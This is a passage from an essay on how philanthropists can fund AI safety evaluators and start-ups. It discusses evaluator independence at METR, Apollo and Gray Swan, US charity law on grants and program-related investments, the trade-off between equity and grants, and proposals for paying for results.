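METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It also cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), or donations made at their direction. This rule is costly if much of the new money for AI safety is going to come from those employees. Staff are also expensive because, as METR explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, it must compete with the developers for researchers who understand their methods.

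Donors have so far been willing to pay for evaluation. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. This is good evidence that evaluation can survive without developers' fees, but it is also a reason not to assume that nonprofits depend on any one funder. The same test can therefore set a high bar for a popular nonprofit. If there were a 70% chance that other donors would pay for METR's next project, a grant would add only 0.3 of a project in expectation, and the company in the earlier example would need to be 1.5 times as good instead of 4.5 times.

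Refusing payment has not made METR fully independent either. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto the report, but they could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information. METR admits that its need for good working relationships influenced this arrangement and made it slower to object when companies removed material. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An evaluator that needs access to unreleased models has to stay on good terms with the companies that control them, even if they don't pay it.

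Apollo Research, which does charge developers, relies on rules to limit the conflict of interest. It restricts how developers may pay it, keeps employees with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation, and declines work that would misrepresent its findings. These rules address the most obvious abuses, but they can't remove Apollo's wish to be hired again.

Gray Swan's position is more commercial. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Link advertises its appearance in 11 recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Gray Swan has reason to keep developers happy both because they are customers and because their approval helps it sell to everyone else. It has more than 20 customers, which should make it less dependent on any one of them. But an evaluator that protects itself by selling to ordinary businesses is turning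 away from the most advanced models, which is the shift Hobbhahn warned about.

Someone other than the developer could choose and pay the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, regulators and an industry-wide levy, but they found little evidence on how well these would work and don't yet recommend any of them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into, so that no evaluator would rely on a contract with a single developer.

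Until such a scheme exists, philanthropy is one of the few sources of money for an evaluation that no developer has commissioned. Investors have little reason to pay for one because it has no customer. A for-profit evaluator that asked for a grant to run one and promised to publish the result whatever it was could therefore clear the bar more easily than its success with investors would suggest.

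## What charity law allows and who keeps the gains

A grant can pay for work that nobody else would fund and still make a company's owners richer. If the interpretability start-up spends its $200,000 grant on a tool, and a buyer later acquires the company because of that tool, the founders and investors keep the proceeds. A funder who dislikes this could buy shares or services from companies wherever a gift would mainly enrich the owners. US charity law encourages this approach, although it allows more gifts to companies than some charities tell their applicants.

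### Gifts to companies

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, decides which organisations count as charities. A charity must serve the public, and any private benefit has to be incidental to its charitable work. The IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019) gives the example of a museum that exhibits and sells the work of promising local artists. The museum doesn't qualify as a charity because the artists receive 90% of each sale, which is more than an incidental benefit. This is so even though the museum promotes the arts and its trustees have no connection with the artists.

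Charities can still give money to companies. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968) let a charity fund organisations that were not charities because the charity paid only for specific projects that served its own purposes, kept control over how the money was used, and kept records to prove it. A grant for the start-up's public tool could meet these conditions, but a grant towards the start-up's general costs would be harder to defend.

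Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, must also exercise "expenditure responsibility." Before making the grant, a foundation has to look into the company's history and managers. The company must promise in writing to repay any money it doesn't spend on the agreed purpose, report every year, open its books and not use the grant for lobbying. It must also keep unspent money in a separate fund for charitable purposes, according to the IRS's *Expenditures for noncharitable purposes* (2012). The foundation then reports the grant to the IRS. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* says the foundation owes tax on the grant if it fails to supervise the spending, obtain the company's reports or report to the IRS. One foundation broke the rules by leaving a grant off its annual return, even though it later corrected the mistake.

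These duties take time, but some foundations accept them. The Kauffman Foundation's *Frequently asked questions* says companies can apply for grants, though the process may take longer than for charities. It suggests that they also consider asking for an investment.

In England and Wales, a charity can likewise fund a company's work if the work serves the charity's purposes and any private benefit is incidental. Since 2016, charities there have had an explicit power to make investments with both charitable and financial aims.

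### Research or commercial testing

An evaluation start-up faces a further difficulty, because US tax law separates scientific research from ordinary commercial testing. The IRS treats research as being in the public interest if, for example, the results are open to everyone on equal terms or the work aims to benefit the public. The research can be applied or basic, but it can't be work that businesses routinely do as part of their operations, such as inspecting products.

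The closest precedent involves a nonprofit that tested new drugs for pharmaceutical companies. The companies chose which drugs to test, paid for the trials and used the results to apply for permission to sell the drugs. Experts ran the trials, and medical journals were free to publish the results. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968) still denied the nonprofit charitable status because it was mainly providing a service to manufacturers. The trials also did not count as "testing for public safety", a separate charitable purpose, because the public could not yet buy the drugs.

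An AI developer that hires a start-up to test a model before release is in much the same position as the drug companies. A charity that paid for the test would be covering one of the developer's business costs, and publishing the results might not be enough to make the test count as research. A study of how to detect deception in AI models, with methods anyone could use, would have a much better claim to being research, as would an evaluation that no developer had ordered.

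The analogy has limits. The ruling was about whether a nonprofit could be a charity, and a charity might be able to fund similar work for another charitable purpose. Testing AI models for dangerous behaviour is also newer and less routine than drug testing, so more of it may count as research. But the ruling suggests that a funder should look at who wants the test and why, rather than assume that all safety testing is charitable.

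### Buying shares with charitable money

A foundation can also make a program-related investment (PRI), which is mainly charitable but may earn a return. Under the US Treasury's rules in the Federal Register (2016), the investment must significantly further the foundation's charitable work, and the foundation must be unwilling to make it otherwise. Earning income or a capital gain also can't be a significant purpose. One sign that a PRI meets this requirement is that investors seeking only profit would refuse the same terms. If a risky investment fails these tests and endangers the foundation's charitable purposes, the foundation can owe a tax of 10% of the amount invested, according to the IRS.

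The Treasury's example of a vaccine company shows how this might work for a safety start-up. The company could develop a vaccine for a disease that mostly affects poor people, but the likely profits are too small to interest it or its competitors. A foundation buys shares in a subsidiary set up to develop the vaccine. In return, the subsidiary must sell the vaccine to poor people at an affordable price and publish its research promptly, though it may secure its patents first. It can charge other customers the market price. An interpretability start-up could make a similar deal, publishing its methods and giving safety researchers cheap access while charging businesses the market price.

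In another example, a foundation buys shares in a new recycling company on the same terms as commercial investors. The company has a few environmentally minded investors but can't raise enough from anyone else because the expected return is too low. The foundation's purchase counts as a PRI even though the company might become very profitable.

This legal test is close to asking whether investors would pay anyway. A foundation that joined Goodfire's $150 million round on the venture firms' terms would struggle to show that profit-seeking investors would have refused those terms. It would have a better case with a start-up that investors had turned down. The Treasury does not treat a start-up's status as a public benefit corporation as decisive. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Program-Related Investments* lists public safety testing as an exception to the charitable purposes that qualify, so an evaluation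 company would need to qualify on other grounds, such as scientific research.

Donors can avoid all these limits by keeping their money outside a charity, though they lose the tax deduction. The limits are conditions of a charity's tax advantages, so people who have paid tax on their money can invest it or give it to a company as they like. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz do some of their giving this way. Good Ventures lists three investments by Good Ventures LLC, a company rather than a foundation, including $5 million in a start-up developing a painkiller. Tallinn also makes his grants to companies through a company.

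### Four ways to pay

A funder that is free to choose still has to decide what it wants from the company. The main options differ in how much control the funder gets, what it gets back, and what incentives the company has.

| Form of funding | Funder's control | What the funder gets back | What the company gains from doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Sets the purpose and can demand reports | Nothing | The promised work, especially if it wants another grant |
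| Recoverable grant | Same as for a grant | At most the original sum, usually | The promised work, but perhaps also avoiding whatever triggers repayment |
| Equity investment | A vote, and sometimes a board seat | A share of profits or of the price in a sale | Whatever raises the company's value |
| Purchase of services | Specifies the work and can refuse to buy again | The work itself | Delivering what the funder ordered |

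Buying an evaluation is the simplest way to get one that no developer wants. The funder pays a fair price, owns or publishes the report, and has no stake in what happens to the company. But the funder needs to know in advance what to order, so buying is a poor way to fund exploratory research.

A recoverable grant is useful when a recipient needs money before another funder has decided. The Long-Term Future Fund's $100,000 advance to NOVID let the app's team start work while SFF considered a larger grant. In EA Funds' examples, the Long-Term Future Fund would get back $50,000 if SFF decided on $150,000, and the full $100,000 if SFF decided on $500,000. The arrangement divided the cost between the two funders but did not determine who kept the gains.

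### What a stake is worth

Suppose a fund pays $500,000 for 10% of a company, and its stake falls to 5% as later investors buy new shares. If the company then sells for $200 million, the fund receives $10 million. With a 1-in-20 chance of that sale and no return otherwise, the expected return is $500,000, the same amount the fund paid. If the fund had given the $500,000 as a grant instead, it would get nothing back, and the $10 million from a sale would go to the company's owners.

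So the shares can be a bad investment and still cost the fund less than a grant. Even with a 1-in-100 chance of the sale, the fund would get back $100,000 on average. An ordinary investor would reject both deals, which would help a foundation argue that it was not investing for profit. With a 1-in-5 chance, the average return would be $2 million, and the company could probably find investors without the fund.

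In practice the gap between shares and a grant is smaller than this. The fund has to pay lawyers and wait years for its money, and later investors often have the right to be paid first if the company sells for a low price. The returns are also very uneven. A fund that made 20 such investments, each with an independent 1-in-20 chance of success, would still have about a 36% chance of getting nothing back (0.95^20). Giving up shares also leaves the founders owning less of the company, so some might turn the money down or care less about the company.

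The same issue arises when a grant pays the founder's salary. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund said it often offered new grantees about 70% of what they could earn in industry. A commenter asked how it avoided overpaying people who also owned shares in a company that the grant might make more valuable. The fund's managers answered many other questions in the discussion, but apparently not that one. The question is hard because a founder's shares might eventually be worth far more than the 30% of salary the founder gives up, or nothing at all. If the fund took some shares in return for the grant, it would at least not have to guess their future value when setting the salary.

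### Roam, Sherlock and OpenAI

The Long-Term Future Fund had already made a small grant to a company that soon became valuable. The fund's *August 2019* (2019) report records $10,000 for the general operating costs of Roam Research, which made note-taking software. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended the grant, had doubted that Roam would attract active users, but its progress changed his mind. He thought the software could become an important tool for people working on problems such as AI safety. He also disclosed that Roam's chief executive was a friend and former housemate.

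About a year later, Roam raised $9 million at a $200 million valuation, according to Clark's *A $200 Million Seed Valuation for Roam Shows Investor Frenzy*. If the fund's $10,000 had bought shares at a $5 million valuation (an invented figure), they would have been worth roughly $400,000 on paper before dilution, or about ten times the fund's average grant.

Such a success is rare, however, and nobody could have counted on it in 2019. Every's *Roam's road ahead* reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator rejected Roam five times. A 0.2% stake might not have seemed worth the legal fees, and the fund could have spent the $400,000 only if it found a buyer for the shares. But a fund that makes many grants to young companies will miss the occasional large return if it never asks for shares.

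Open Philanthropy made a grant to Sherlock Biosciences, a company developing quick, cheap tests for viruses, and separately bought shares in it. The grant, recommended in January 2019, was for up to $17.5 million over five years (Open Philanthropy, *Sherlock Biosciences*). According to Youngs and Somerville (2019), *Explaining Our Bet on Sherlock Biosciences’ Innovations in Viral Diagnostics*, Open Philanthropy funded the company because investors seemed more interested in other uses of the technology and because tests for rare outbreaks had a poor commercial record. Of 14 Ebola tests approved during one epidemic, only two were still available for the next.

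The grant made the virus test a priority for Sherlock. It came with a budget and milestones, and a joint committee met often to discuss the research. The investment was meant to help the company as a whole, because a financially healthy Sherlock would be better able to finish the test. Youngs and Somerville expected a return but were prepared to lose the money.

The interpretability start-up could ask for the same combination, with a grant for the public tool and an investment in the business that would maintain it. The funder's shares would entitle it to part of any gain from the grant. But combining the two takes much more work than making a single payment, and may be worthwhile only for large sums.

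Funding a nonprofit doesn't settle who will keep the gains. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit with no shares to offer. Open Philanthropy's executive director at the time, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, which gave the funder some influence. Two years later OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that became one of the world's most valuable companies, and the grant gave Open Philanthropy no financial claim on it. OpenAI's nonprofit kept a stake, so some of the gains stayed with a charity, but not one that Open Philanthropy controlled. A funder could ask any nonprofit that might start a company to agree in advance on what the charity will receive, with Ought's stake in Elicit as one model.

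### Paying for results

In the comments under his essay with Carol N, Austin Chen proposes that new safety organisations be companies by default and sell shares to many small and medium-sized funders, some of them charities. Large foundations such as Coefficient Giving would pay for results after the work was finished, through prizes or retrospective grants. Investors would put money in early because they expected to receive part of those payments.

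His models are Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government promised to buy Covid vaccines before they existed, and Frontier, a group of companies led by Stripe that promises to buy carbon removal. Both buyers create a market for something that would otherwise have too few customers. If this worked for AI safety, a company could earn money from research that businesses would never buy, and its owners would profit only if the research succeeded.

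Manifund's incubator, Surplus, is a small trial of the first half of this plan. It offered founders a three-month programme in San Francisco from late July 2026, with seed funding and a chance to pitch to investors and philanthropic funders. Its organisers encourage founders to form companies and expect ordinary shares to reward those who succeed, perhaps along with prizes or retrospective payments for work that benefits the public. Surplus can test whether good founders want to work this way, but without a large buyer of results it can't test whether investors would back safety work that has no other customers.

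One objection to the plan is that owning shares may bias a funder's judgement. A fund that owns 5% of an evaluation company gains when AI developers hire the company, so it has a reason to overlook reports that are too kind to those developers. It may also keep supporting a weak company to protect its earlier investment. Funders are not impartial without shares either, as Zhu's friendship with Roam's chief executive shows, but shares add a bias that grows with the company's value. Chen's plan partly deals with this because the foundations that judge the results wouldn't own shares in the companies. That separation would fail if the same few donors funded both the foundations and the early investors.

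Stewart also doubts Chen's view that early-stage funding is outside Coefficient Giving's core competence. Chen asks whether the people in charge of it have founded successful organisations. Stewart replied that most venture capitalists haven't either, and that Coefficient Giving has guided hundreds of organisations through their early years. He also warned that people who distribute money on a funder's behalf often spend too little of it, because doing the job well takes perhaps a fifth of their working time. A network of small investors in safety companies could easily have the same problem.

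Setting a price for results is a more serious difficulty. A government can count doses of vaccine, and a buyer of carbon removal can pay by the tonne, but nobody can count the disasters that a monitoring tool prevented. Uncertainty about payment would also put investors off. Suppose a foundation offers $5 million for a new way to detect deception, and an investor thinks the project has a 20% chance of success. The investor's expected payment is $1 million if the foundation is certain to pay for a success, but only $500,000 if there is a 50% chance that it will decide the result doesn't count.

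Narrow results would be the easiest to price. A foundation could promise to pay for a tool that catches an agreed share of hidden attacks in a test the company hasn't seen, though companies might then build tools that pass the test and do little else. A study that changes how developers think about deception would be much harder to value. Chen admits that pricing such work is "very not trivial" and would need teams of capable grantmakers. They would have better evidence than grantmakers have now because they would be judging finished work, but the plan is supposed to relieve a shortage of grantmakers and would still depend on them.
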